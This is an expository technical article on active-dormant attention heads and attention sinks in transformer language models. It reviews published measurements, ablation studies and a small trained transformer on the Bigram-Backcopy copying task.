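# Active-dormant attention heads in language models

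## What an attention head computes and what it means for one to be dormant

An active-dormant attention head contributes to a language model's predictions on some inputs and adds almost nothing on others. Large language models are transformers, networks in which many attention heads carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. In trained models, a large share of these heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, even when that token is irrelevant to what follows. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, proposed that a head in this state is dormant, and that the same head becomes active on particular tokens or kinds of text. If a head is dormant on most of a dataset, researchers who average its effect over that dataset can mistake it for useless, even though the model depends on it in a few places.

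### How a head produces its output

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and many models put a special beginning-of-sequence marker in front. The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer has a group of attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Both read the residual stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

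Let $x_i$ be the residual vector at position $i$ after a normalization step that rescales it to a standard length. The head multiplies this vector by learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, which encodes what would be relevant at position $i$, and a key $k_i = W_K x_i$, which encodes what the token has to offer to later positions. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ is the attention logit

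$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each query and key. A causal mask then excludes every token after position $i$, because during training the model must predict those tokens and would otherwise be able to copy them. The softmax function converts the remaining logits into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

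Finally the head averages the value states of the tokens, using these weights:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = W_O W_V x_j.$$

The value state $v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ contributes when the head attends to it. The layer sums the outputs $o_i$ of all its heads and adds the total to the residual stream.

The weights $a_{ij}$ are all positive and sum to one, so a head must distribute a full unit of attention even when no earlier token is relevant. If it spreads that unit evenly, it adds an average of unrelated value states to the residual stream. It cannot give any token a weight of exactly zero because, as *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) points out, that would require an infinite gap between two logits. Value states that point in opposite directions could cancel, but a head can more reliably keep its output small by putting nearly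 all of its weight on a token whose value state has a small norm.

A small calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose the first token has a value state of norm (length) 0.1 and all other tokens have value states of norm 10. At a position where the head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token and 0.05 on the others, its output satisfies

$$\|o_i\| \le 0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 0.595.$$

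When the same head attends to the other tokens, the norm of its output can reach 10, about seventeen times as much. Most of the 0.595 comes from the 5 per cent of attention that goes to ordinary tokens. Raising the first token's share to 0.99 lowers the bound to about 0.2, but this requires a wider gap between the logits. With 100 other tokens whose logits are equal, the first token's logit must exceed theirs by about 7.5 for a share of 0.95 and about 9.2 for a share of 0.99. The first token's small value state matters as much as the concentration of attention. If that value state also had norm 10, the output could have norm 10 however sharply the head attended to the first token.

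### Attention sinks, value-state drains and residual-state peaks

An attention sink is the pattern in which a head puts most of its attention on a token with little relevant content, called the sink token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), where they were trying to run models on very long texts. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory, so they tried storing only the most recent ones. They measured the effect with perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. When Llama 2 13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

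The collapse follows from the softmax formula. The first tokens contribute most of the denominator, so deleting them increases the weights of all the remaining tokens. In the calculation above, the total attention on ordinary tokens would rise from 0.05 to 1, and a head that had added almost nothing would start to add vectors of norm up to 10. The meaning of the first tokens seems to matter little, since Xiao and colleagues replaced all four with line breaks and still obtained a perplexity of 5.60.

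*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that others had seen the pattern earlier, under names such as "null attention" and "no-op". The pattern is also very common. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, the paper found that almost 80 per cent of all attention went to the beginning-of-sequence marker.

A value-state drain is the unusually small norm of a sink token's value state. Guo and colleagues show that when Llama 3.1 8B processes a short input, the value states of the beginning-of-sequence marker are much smaller on average, across layers and heads, than those of the other tokens. The same marker shows a residual-state peak, meaning that its vector in the residual stream is far longer than those of other tokens. In this model, the peak is present in every layer except the first and last (layers 1 to 30, counting from zero).

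The peak comes from very few coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe individual entries that can be 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these entries occur at two fixed coordinates. Across the models studied, their values stay largely constant whatever the input.

The longest residual vector can yield the shortest value state because the normalization step before each head removes differences in length, and the value matrix can map the remaining direction to a vector near zero. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured this pattern in Llama 3 8B in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. From an early layer onwards, the first token has a much larger residual norm than the other tokens but much smaller keys and values. Its logits are high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens'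 queries, which outweighs the key's small length.

### Which tokens become sinks

The causal mask makes the first token a reliable place for a head to put unused attention, for two reasons. First, every later position can attend to it, whereas a token in the middle of a text is available only to the positions after it. Xiao and colleagues think this is why models learn to use initial tokens for this purpose. Second, the first token can attend only to itself. Gu and colleagues note that its vector at each layer therefore depends on the token alone, so it can work like a fixed bias term.

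Tokens other than the first can also have massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found them at the starting token and at the first period or line break. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral 7B they appear at the first period instead of the starting token, but move to the beginning-of-sequence marker if one opens the text. Words with weak meaning, such as "and", "of" and "from", can also have them, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

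Models of similar size can have their attention sinks at different tokens. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, plotted attention in several models on one multiple-choice question about computer science. Llama 3.1 8B used the first token as its sink, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B each divided the attention between two sinks, and Qwen2.5 7B tended to use the second token. Many studies detect sinks by the first-token weight, which is a head's attention to the first token averaged over all positions of an input. This number will be low for a head whose sink is at another token.

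Across architectures, sink tokens carry little information. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report separator markers as sinks in older text models such as BERT, and background patches as sinks in image models. They add that a token is a sink only if the attention it receives is out of proportion to what it contributes. A head that attends strongly to a relevant word is working normally.

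### Early explanations

Xiao and colleagues explained sinks as tokens that receive surplus attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is a good match. This explains why attention concentrates on the sink, but not why the sink's value state is small.

Bondarenko and colleagues studied why transformers lose accuracy under quantization, which stores a model's numbers at low precision. They traced the loss to extreme values, and those values to heads that learn to leave the residual stream unchanged. In BERT, such a head gave almost all its attention to separator markers, periods and commas, whose value states were small. On other inputs, the head moved part of its attention to content tokens and so updated only some positions.

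Barbero and colleagues asked what a model gains from having many dormant heads. Each attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens, and repeated mixing makes them harder to tell apart. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) compares the analogous process in graph neural networks to stirring many colours of paint until one remains. Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks slow the mixing in language models. They tested Google's Gemma 7B by changing a single word in an input, for instance "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they had removed the beginning-of-sequence marker.

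These accounts are largely compatible. The first two concern what a single head does when it has nothing useful to add, and the third concerns the benefit to the whole network. None of them alone shows how training produces the pattern, which is what Guo and colleagues set out to show.

### Dormant at a token and dormant over an input

Guo and colleagues define a head as active at a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and dormant if it contributes minimally. They use the term "trigger tokens" for tokens that make a head active. The head attends to relevant context at trigger tokens and mainly to the sink at all others. The definition has no numerical threshold. Guo and colleagues also apply the words more loosely to whole kinds of text, as with a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and dormant on encyclopedia prose.

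Sandoval-Segura and colleagues classify a head over a whole input instead, and use the word "inactive". Their most successful measure takes the norm of the head's output, averages it over the $N$ positions of the input, and divides by the same average for all $H$ heads in the layer:

$$r_h = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \|o_i^{(h)}\|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \|o_i^{(g)}\|}.$$

A head is inactive on that input if $r_h$ falls below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, the inactive heads are those whose outputs are less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. $r_h$ is calculated separately for each input, so a head can be inactive on one question and active on the next. Because the measure uses outputs rather than attention weights, it also detects heads that divide their attention among several tokens with small value states.

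Guo and colleagues include the output matrix $W_O$ in the value state because the product is what reaches the residual stream. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead measure the vector before that multiplication, arguing that $W_O$ mixes the heads together and that the contributions of two heads may cancel in the sum. In the three models where they tried both versions, the share of heads they could remove with little loss of performance was similar on average.

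It matters more whether activity is measured at each token or averaged over a whole input. Suppose the head from the earlier calculation receives an input of 100 tokens, two of which are triggers. Its output has a norm of about 0.6 at 98 positions and 10 at the other two, so its average is 0.79. If the layer's average is 8, then $r_h$ is just under 0.1 and the head counts as inactive on this input, even though it is fully active at two tokens and may decide the prediction there. When a percentage of heads is reported as inactive, those heads may therefore still act at a few positions.

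Researchers use ablation to test whether the model needs what a head adds. The norm of the head's output isn't enough to determine this, since a short vector may matter more than a long one. In zero ablation, they replace the head's output with zero and measure the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) or its accuracy on a task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which preserves any constant vector the head adds everywhere and removes only what varies with the input.

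## Heads in trained language models that act only on certain inputs

The clearest published case of an active-dormant head in a large language model is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, which is dormant on encyclopedia articles and active on computer code. Guo and colleagues first saw a head switch between the two states in a very small transformer that they trained on an artificial copying task, and then looked for the same behaviour in full-sized models.

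### A head that responds to code

Guo and colleagues took their texts from RedPajama, a public collection that reproduces the training data of the first Llama models. They drew three random samples from its Wikipedia part and three from its GitHub part, which is mostly program code. For each sample they plotted Head 25's attention map, a grid with one row for each position and one column for each token that the position can attend to. An attention sink appears as a single bright column. Head 25 produced this column on the Wikipedia samples. On the GitHub samples it attended to many different tokens, in patterns that varied between samples.

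They then applied zero ablation to the head and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss rose clearly on GitHub text and hardly changed on Wikipedia text.

The map shows where the head attends, but a head that attends to a sink could still add a constant vector that later layers use. Zero ablation removes any such vector, and it barely changed the loss on Wikipedia, so the model does not depend much on one there. On code, the ablation confirms that the head's varied attention affects the predictions.

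Whatever switches a head on or off for a whole kind of text must lie in the queries and keys of the later tokens, because the first token's key and value state do not depend on the text that follows. By layer 16, the residual stream includes the output of sixteen earlier layers, so the vector at a comma can encode that the comma is in a program. A head in the first layer can use only the token and its position. Guo and colleagues examined one such head, head 31 in layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B, on a short test phrase. The queries of all tokens were nearly orthogonal to every key except that of the beginning-of-sequence marker, so the head was a sink before any information had moved between positions.

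A moderate change in the logits can activate a dormant head. In the earlier example with 100 other tokens, the first token took 95 per cent of the attention because its logit was about 7.5 above theirs. A gap of 4.6 would give it half, and a gap of 2 only 7 per cent. If the queries in a program match the first token's key a little less well, or match the keys of other tokens a little better, most of the attention moves to those other tokens.

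The second sink that Llama 2 uses on prose is the first delimiter, such as a period. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model uses delimiters as sinks if it was trained on little code, since delimiters carry more meaning in code than in prose. By their estimates, code made up at most 8 per cent of Llama 2's training data and about 17 per cent of Llama 3.1's, and Llama 3.1 has only one sink on prose. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fits this explanation poorly, because it also has two sinks but about 14 per cent of its training corpus was code (411 billion of roughly three trillion tokens). Three models are too few to confirm or rule out the explanation.

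It is also unclear what triggers head 25. Code differs from prose in its brackets, indentation, short lines and many repeated names, and the head could be responding to any of these. A loss averaged over a domain doesn't show whether the head matters throughout a program or only at a few positions. Testing the head on prose laid out like a program, or on code without indentation, would help separate these possibilities.

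### Two less tidy heads, and the limits of chosen examples

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues show two more heads from the same layer. Unlike head 25, head 28 is more dormant on GitHub text and more active on Wikipedia. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but they saw no difference between the two domains.

Head 25 is more active on GitHub than on Wikipedia, while head 28 is less active on GitHub, so the kind of text affects different heads in different ways. If code weakened attention sinks in general, for example because it contains more unusual tokens, both heads would be more active on GitHub. Head 20 has similar average activity on the two sources, so a researcher who compared only those averages might wrongly conclude that it never switches.

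Guo and colleagues say that many heads depend on context in this way, and that they chose to discuss head 25 because it was easy to interpret when it activates. The three heads they display are all in a single layer of a model with 1,024 heads. These examples show that such heads exist in a trained language model, but the researchers do not estimate how common they are.

When examples are chosen after looking at many heads, some may also fit the pattern by chance. If a head's activity varied from sample to sample for reasons unrelated to the domain, there would be a one in twenty chance that all three GitHub samples ranked above all three Wikipedia samples, because there are twenty ways to choose three samples out of six. Among 1,024 such heads, about 51 would show this ranking by chance. Head 25's pattern is unlikely to be accidental, given its sharp contrast and how much the loss on code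 depends on it. Six samples are weak evidence for a milder tendency like that of head 28.

Attention maps can also mislead because two different computations can produce the same bright column, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. In one, the sink's value state is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing. In the other, which they call broadcast, the sink's value state is of ordinary size and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. They found both in vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches. A head that broadcasts is active in the sense used here, although its map looks dormant. Guo and colleagues report an ablation result only for head 25, so the case for heads 20 and 28 depends more on their maps.

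Some heads in vision models also form attention sinks only on certain inputs. Fesser and colleagues measured how often each head in DINOv2-L, an image model from Meta, has a sink. Some heads had one on nearly 80 per cent of the images, while neighbouring heads in the same layer never had one.

### Heads that respond to a token or a pattern

A head in Google's Gemma 7B has a much narrower trigger, an apostrophe as the preceding token. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) calls it an apostrophe head and gives an example of four tokens: the beginning-of-sequence marker, "I", an apostrophe and "m". The head attends to the apostrophe at the "m" and to the marker at every other token. In a longer example with three apostrophes, the token after each apostrophe attends to it in the same way. The head presumably helps the model recognise that the "m" belongs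 to a contraction.

The head responds to "m" because an apostrophe comes immediately before it, and it would respond to "s" or "ll" in the same position. It therefore has to detect both what the earlier token is and how far away it is.

Gemma makes this possible through rotary positional encoding, a method that builds positions into the queries and keys. The model divides each query and each key into pairs of coordinates, and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since the query and the key both turn, only the difference between their angles affects the logit:

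$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m=1}^{d/2} q_i^{(m)} \cdot R\big((j-i)\,g_m\big)\, k_j^{(m)}.$$

Here $q_i^{(m)}$ and $k_j^{(m)}$ are the $m$-th pairs of coordinates, $R(\theta)$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta$, and $g_m$ is the frequency of the pair. The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) for each token of distance, and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. Fast pairs can therefore distinguish the previous token from the one before it, while slow pairs respond to content at almost any distance. In the keys of the apostrophe head, the highest frequencies detect an apostrophe at exactly the previous position. The paper interprets a band of low frequencies as letting the head attend to the marker when the previous token is not an apostrophe.

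The two parts compete in the softmax. If the marker's logit is 7.5 above those of the ordinary tokens, as before, the head is dormant by default. For an apostrophe to receive 95 per cent of the attention, its logit must exceed the marker's by about 3. A distant apostrophe, or any other token in the previous position, does not reach that logit, so the head stays dormant.

This arrangement might fail in very long texts. *Round and Round We Go!* proves that, with a single pair of coordinates, no head can keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token once the text is long enough, because even a slow rotation eventually turns the key away from the query. At the slowest frequency given above, the key turns by one radian after 10,000 tokens. If query and key were aligned at the start, this reduces the pair's contribution to 54 per cent of its initial value. A head that relies on such a pair to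 keep its attention on the marker could then attend to other tokens and begin to add unwanted vectors. The theorem covers a simplified head, so this is only a conjecture for the apostrophe head. Llama 3 uses lower frequencies, which would postpone the problem.

Some heads in the same model have no such resting state. One head in Gemma 7B's first layer always attends to the previous token, and another always attends to the current token, so their attention depends only on position. The apostrophe head also attends to the previous token, but only when a condition is met, so it needs another token to attend to the rest of the time.

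Barbero and colleagues later cited the apostrophe head as an example of one that uses the marker to do nothing. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, treats it and Guo and colleagues' head 25 as instances of the same behaviour, in which a head performs its function when a trigger appears and otherwise leaves the residual stream unchanged. However, the evidence for the apostrophe head shows it switching from one token to the next, whereas the evidence for head 25 compares whole samples. Token-by-token measurements might show that head 25 also switches many times within one program.

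Induction heads respond to a more abstract pattern, the repetition of earlier text. If an article mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie", an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie", the token that followed the first one, and makes the model more likely to predict it. When the current token has not occurred before, the head has nothing to copy and presumably attends mostly to the first token.

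The best evidence here comes from heads closely related to induction heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, a task in which a model sees several sums whose answers are all one too high and has to answer the next sum in the same way. These heads carry over a rule, "add one", whereas an ordinary induction head carries over a token. Many of them attend to the beginning-of-sequence marker, usually at positions that have no causal role in the task. The active-dormant account predicts this, since a head that is active at a few decisive positions should be dormant at the others. But the observation comes from attention maps and shares their weakness, and an ordinary induction head could behave differently on text without repetitions.

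### How many heads change with the input

Measuring how common such heads are requires counting them across all the heads of a model, not just studying individual cases. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for six models in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, the first version of their study of inactive heads. They used the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. In this version they still called a head "dormant" if it was inactive over a whole question, and they set the threshold for $r_h$ at 0.478.

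| Model | Heads | Dormant on all questions | Dormant on 95% of questions | Dormant on 0–3% of questions | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 1 | 16 (1.6%) | 63.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 46 (4.5%) | 73.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 1 | 23 (3.4%) | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 1 | 29 (2.8%) | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 (0.8%) | 81.9% | 17.3% |
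| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 12 | 36 (1.9%) | 73.6% | 24.5% |

The last column is calculated from the others by subtraction. Permanently dormant heads are rare, and every model except Qwen2.5 14B has at most one. Llama 3.1 8B has the most heads that are dormant on 95 per cent of the questions, but each of those heads is active on at least one question. Most heads are almost always active. In each model, a sixth to a third of the heads are neither almost always active nor almost always dormant, and their state depends on the question.

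These intermediate heads account for much of the dormancy in an average forward pass. About 14 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B are dormant on an average MMLU question. Heads that are dormant on 95 per cent of the questions contribute at most 4.5 percentage points, and mostly active heads contribute at most 2.2 (3 per cent of 73.2). At least 7.3 of the 14 points, or about half, must come from heads that are dormant on some questions and active on others.

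The last column overstates the number of active-dormant heads, though it is hard to say how many really switch. At the threshold of 0.478, a head can produce almost half the layer's average output and still count as dormant. A head whose output stays close to that level can also cross the threshold from one question to the next without changing much. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose 0.478 because, across their experiments, it was best at identifying heads that a model can do without. With a threshold of 0.3, on a benchmark of school science questions, only 3.2 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.3 per cent of those in OLMo 2 7B counted as dormant.

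The count is too low in other respects. It excludes heads that switch between active and dormant within a question, as the apostrophe head can. MMLU questions also share a single format, a stem and four lettered answers, so a head that looks almost always dormant on them may be active on text in other formats.

The location of dormant heads in a network seems to depend on how training went. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B all have 32 layers of 32 heads, but their dormant heads are in different places. The pattern in Llama 3.2 3B looks like a reduced copy of the one in Llama 3.1 8B, and the last four heads of the layers have similar dormancy counts at corresponding depths in both models. Meta made the smaller model by removing parts of the larger one, and the remaining heads evidently kept similar patterns of dormancy.

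More recent work reports total attention, which is harder to interpret. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B at 102,400 positions, taken from 100 stretches of text of 2,048 tokens each. Sink tokens received 60 per cent of the attention. With the sinks excluded, nearly half of the heads attended most to distant content, and most of the others to nearby tokens. A third of the heads accounted for half of the attention that did not go to sinks. The heads that attend most to distant content may be ones that are active only when a text refers back to something far away, but totals over all positions cannot confirm this. A head that gives the sink 60 per cent of its attention on average could do so at every position, or it could switch between giving the sink everything at six positions out of ten and nothing at the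 other four.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) compares the heads of a layer to a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. It treats the sink as a gate that controls how much each head contributes. In standard models, the study estimates a head's activity from its attention to the first token, but acknowledges that this misses sinks at other tokens. The problem persists in newer designs such as DeepSeek-V4 (2026), where the first token can still receive a substantial share of attention despite a built-in parameter meant to take up the surplus. The study therefore recommends looking for any component that combines a high attention weight with a small value norm. Punctuation needs particular care because a period may gather information from the words before it, and a head that attends to the period may be reading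 that information.

### Which texts leave more heads dormant

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also asked what kind of text leaves many heads dormant. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 samples from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and cut each sample to 500 tokens so that length differences would not affect the result. They recorded the percentage of heads that were dormant over each whole sample, using the same threshold of 0.478.

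They read more than 100 of the samples with the most and fewest dormant heads. Those with the most were mainly prose or conversation, while those with the fewest were technical or heavily structured, with citations, code, mathematics, web links and lists. This agrees with the behaviour of head 25 in Llama 2 and extends the pattern from one head to the total number of dormant heads in a model.

They tested how well simple properties of a text predict its percentage of dormant heads. The best single predictor was alphabet density, the share of letters among all characters except spaces, question marks and exclamation marks. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat." has 17 letters among 18 characters, a density of 0.94. The line of code "for i in range(10):" has 11 letters among 16 characters, a density of 0.69. Alphabet density explained 29.5 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation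 of about 0.54. A language score, the probability an automatic classifier assigns to the text being English, explained 18.3 per cent. Alphabet density plus 0.3 times the language score explained 35.8 per cent. Perplexity explained only 4.3 per cent.

All of these correlations are positive, so texts that contain more letters and look more like English tend to have more dormant heads. These measurements by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conflict with their own proposed explanation. They suggest that fluent English might lead to fewer dormant heads because it has a consistent structure on which models train heavily.

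A better explanation may be that structured text contains the patterns that specialised heads act on. A program has brackets to match and variable names to recall, and a bibliography has a fixed format to follow. A head specialised for one of these patterns has nothing to act on in ordinary prose. The difficulty of the text seems to matter little. Texts with high perplexity had slightly more dormant heads, whereas they would have had fewer if heads became active whenever the next word was hard to predict. The language score is also a poor guide to heads that respond to a particular language, such as French, because a low score in a mostly English collection tends to mark formulas, code and reference lists.

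The measure complicates any such explanation because it compares each head's output norm with the average for its layer. Consider a layer of 32 heads that all produce outputs of norm 1. If one head's output grows to norm 40 on some text, the layer's average rises to 2.2. The other 31 heads now have a ratio of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so they all count as dormant although their outputs have not changed. The example is extreme, but a few heads with very large outputs could account for part of the difference between prose and code. Measuring each head's output norm on both kinds of text, before dividing by the layer's average, would show how much.

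## A small transformer trained to copy only after trigger tokens

Nobody knows exactly which tokens activate head 25 in Llama 2, or at which it should be dormant. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a very small transformer on an artificial task, Bigram-Backcopy, for which they chose the trigger tokens themselves. They could then check whether the small transformer's head was active at those tokens and dormant at all others.

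### The Bigram-Backcopy task

The data are sequences of characters that each begin with a start token. A random process generates most of the characters from bigram statistics, so the probability of each character depends only on the one before it. After "q", for example, the process nearly always produces "u". Guo and colleagues estimated these probabilities from tiny Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's writing, and used a vocabulary of 64 characters.

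The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the process ignores the bigram statistics and repeats the character that came just before the trigger. If $x_i$ is the character at position $i$ and $P$ is the table of bigram probabilities, then

$$x_{i+1} = \begin{cases} x_{i-1} & \text{if } x_i \text{ is "t", "e" or a space,} \\ \text{a random draw from } P(\cdot \mid x_i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

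The process might, for instance, produce the sequence "cotorers s":

| Position | Current token | How the process chooses the next character | Next character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | random draw | c |
| 1 | c | random draw, given "c" | o |
| 2 | o | random draw, given "o" | t |
| 3 | t | copy of the character before "t" | o |
| 4 | o | random draw, given "o" | r |
| 5 | r | random draw, given "r" | e |
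| 6 | e | copy of the character before "e" | r |
| 7 | r | random draw, given "r" | s |
| 8 | s | random draw, given "s" | space |
| 9 | space | copy of the character before the space | s |

Every trigger here stands between two identical characters. This is true of all sequences that start with a non-trigger, because each trigger then follows a non-trigger, which the process copies right after the trigger. A model therefore never has to copy a trigger. If the first character is a trigger, the token before it is the start token, so anyone rebuilding the task needs a rule for that case or can avoid it by drawing the first character from the 61 non-triggers.

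*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design, using the same Shakespeare statistics but a different rule for triggers. Within a sequence, the same character always follows a given trigger, for instance "b" after "a", but that character can differ between sequences. Predicting it takes an induction head and a second head in an earlier layer. A two-layer model predicted over 99 per cent of these characters correctly when the trigger had already appeared in the sequence, while a one-layer model reached about 55 per cent. Copying the preceding character is easier, and a single head can do it.

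Bietti and colleagues had already seen an induction head that depended on triggers. It acted only on the triggers when they were the same in all sequences, but on every repeated character when they varied between sequences.

### The model and its training

Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head and one MLP. They used the Adam optimizer with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.01. Training ran for 10,000 steps, each on 512 newly generated sequences of 256 tokens, for a total of about 1.3 billion tokens. Because the sequences were always new, the model could not succeed by memorising them. Its final predictions were close to the best possible, and the results were consistent across random seeds.

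The MLP processes one position at a time, so it can learn which characters tend to follow "o", but at a "t" it has no information about the preceding character unless the attention head supplies it by attending one position back. At non-triggers the head can't improve the prediction, because the next character depends only on the current one.

The head must therefore attend to different places depending on the current character. Guo and colleagues prove that this is possible by constructing suitable queries and keys. Each position $i$ has its own direction $\eta_i$, perpendicular to all the others, and

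$$k_i = \eta_i, \qquad q_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\, \eta_{i-1} & \text{if } x_i \text{ is a trigger,} \\ \alpha\, \eta_0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A trigger's query then matches only the key of the preceding position, with a logit of $\lambda$. Any other character's query matches only the start token's key, with a logit of $\alpha$. All other logits are zero. At the end of a sequence, where there are 255 other tokens, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ must each be about 8.5 for the matched token to receive 95 per cent of the attention.

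### What the trained head does

The trained head behaved much like this construction. At non-triggers it put most of its attention on the start token, and at triggers it attended to the preceding character. In "cotorers s", it would attend to the first "o" when it reached the "t", then return to the start token at the next "o".

The start token also had the smallest value state in the sequence that Guo and colleagues show. Ordinary characters cannot all have small value states, because the head must be able to copy any of them after a trigger. The start token has no content to copy, so its value state can shrink without harm.

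The same argument applies to the triggers, which the head never has to copy. This may explain why other attention maps in the appendix show triggers acting as sinks on some inputs and a few non-triggers departing from the usual pattern. Guo and colleagues remark that the task requires several sink tokens, but this seems inconsistent with their own construction, which solves the task in the limit of large logits with the start token as its only sink.

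Attention to the start token began to rise as the model got better at copying, forming the sink. The model's copying predictions were nearly optimal within the first 1,000 steps, and its bigram predictions slightly earlier. Attention to the start token kept rising, and that token's value state kept shrinking, long after the model had learned the task. The paper's mathematical analysis was meant to explain this continued drift.

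*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (Bu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a standard transformer and found the same pattern. Attention from non-trigger tokens collapsed onto the start token, whose value state shrank towards zero during training.

### Removing the head and removing the MLP

Guo and colleagues then zero-ablated the trained model's head and MLP, one at a time, and measured the loss after triggers separately from the loss after other characters.

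| Component removed | Predictions after triggers | Predictions after other characters |
|---|---|---|
| Head | worse than a random guess | unaffected |
| MLP | clearly better than a random guess | close to a random guess |

The two removals form a double dissociation, because removing the head mainly damages copying and removing the MLP mainly damages the bigram predictions. Removing only the head would have left open the possibility that copying is more easily harmed by any damage to the network, but the result of removing the MLP rules this out. The separation is not perfect, however. Without the MLP, copying remains far better than chance but may be worse than in the intact model.

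The evidence for head 25 in Llama 2 lacks this control. Removing any head might hurt predictions on code more than predictions on Wikipedia text. Ruling this out would require a component whose removal hurts predictions on Wikipedia text but not on code.

The ablations are also stronger evidence than the attention map. As with head 25 on Wikipedia text, the unchanged loss at non-triggers rules out the possibility that the head adds a constant vector that the model depends on there. At triggers, the ablation shows that the model depends on the head's output, while the map shows only that the head attends to the right character.

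Without its head, the model's loss at triggers was above $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$, the loss of a uniform guess among 64 characters. The MLP still received the trigger as input, and a model could beat a uniform guess by learning from the trigger alone which characters usually come before a "t". The MLP presumably failed to do so because it had always received the head's output during training. Part of the increase in loss therefore comes from giving the MLP an unfamiliar input. Training a new model without a head would show how much the missing information alone raises the loss.

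### Changing the attention function or the start token

Guo and colleagues predicted that replacing softmax with ReLU attention would remove the sink. ReLU attention turns negative logits into weights of zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, so a head can add nothing by giving every token zero weight. With ReLU attention, both kinds of prediction reached the best possible loss after 200 steps. The start token's logits did not grow, and its value state did not shrink.

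The ReLU model still had to copy after triggers and leave the bigram predictions undisturbed, so it also needed a head that acts conditionally. Softmax attention meets that need by forming a sink. Bu and colleagues object that replacing softmax is a fundamental change that might limit what a larger model can compute.

They tried a smaller change on the same task, which keeps softmax and multiplies each token's value state by a gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1:

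$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_j\, a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

When the gate depended on the token's input vector, the sink and the value-state drain weakened. When it depended on the value state itself, the model learned the task equally well, attention was more evenly spread, and the start token's value state stayed about as large as those of other tokens.

It is less clear whether the head in this last model is dormant at non-triggers. The gate $g_j$ is the same for every later position, so it cannot block an "o" at a non-trigger and let it through at a trigger. If the head spreads its attention over ordinary characters, it will add a mixture of their value states. Over a long sequence that mixture would be nearly constant, and the MLP could learn to compensate for it. Bu and colleagues based their comparison on attention maps, norms and training curves. Zeroing the head would show whether the model depends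 on that mixture.

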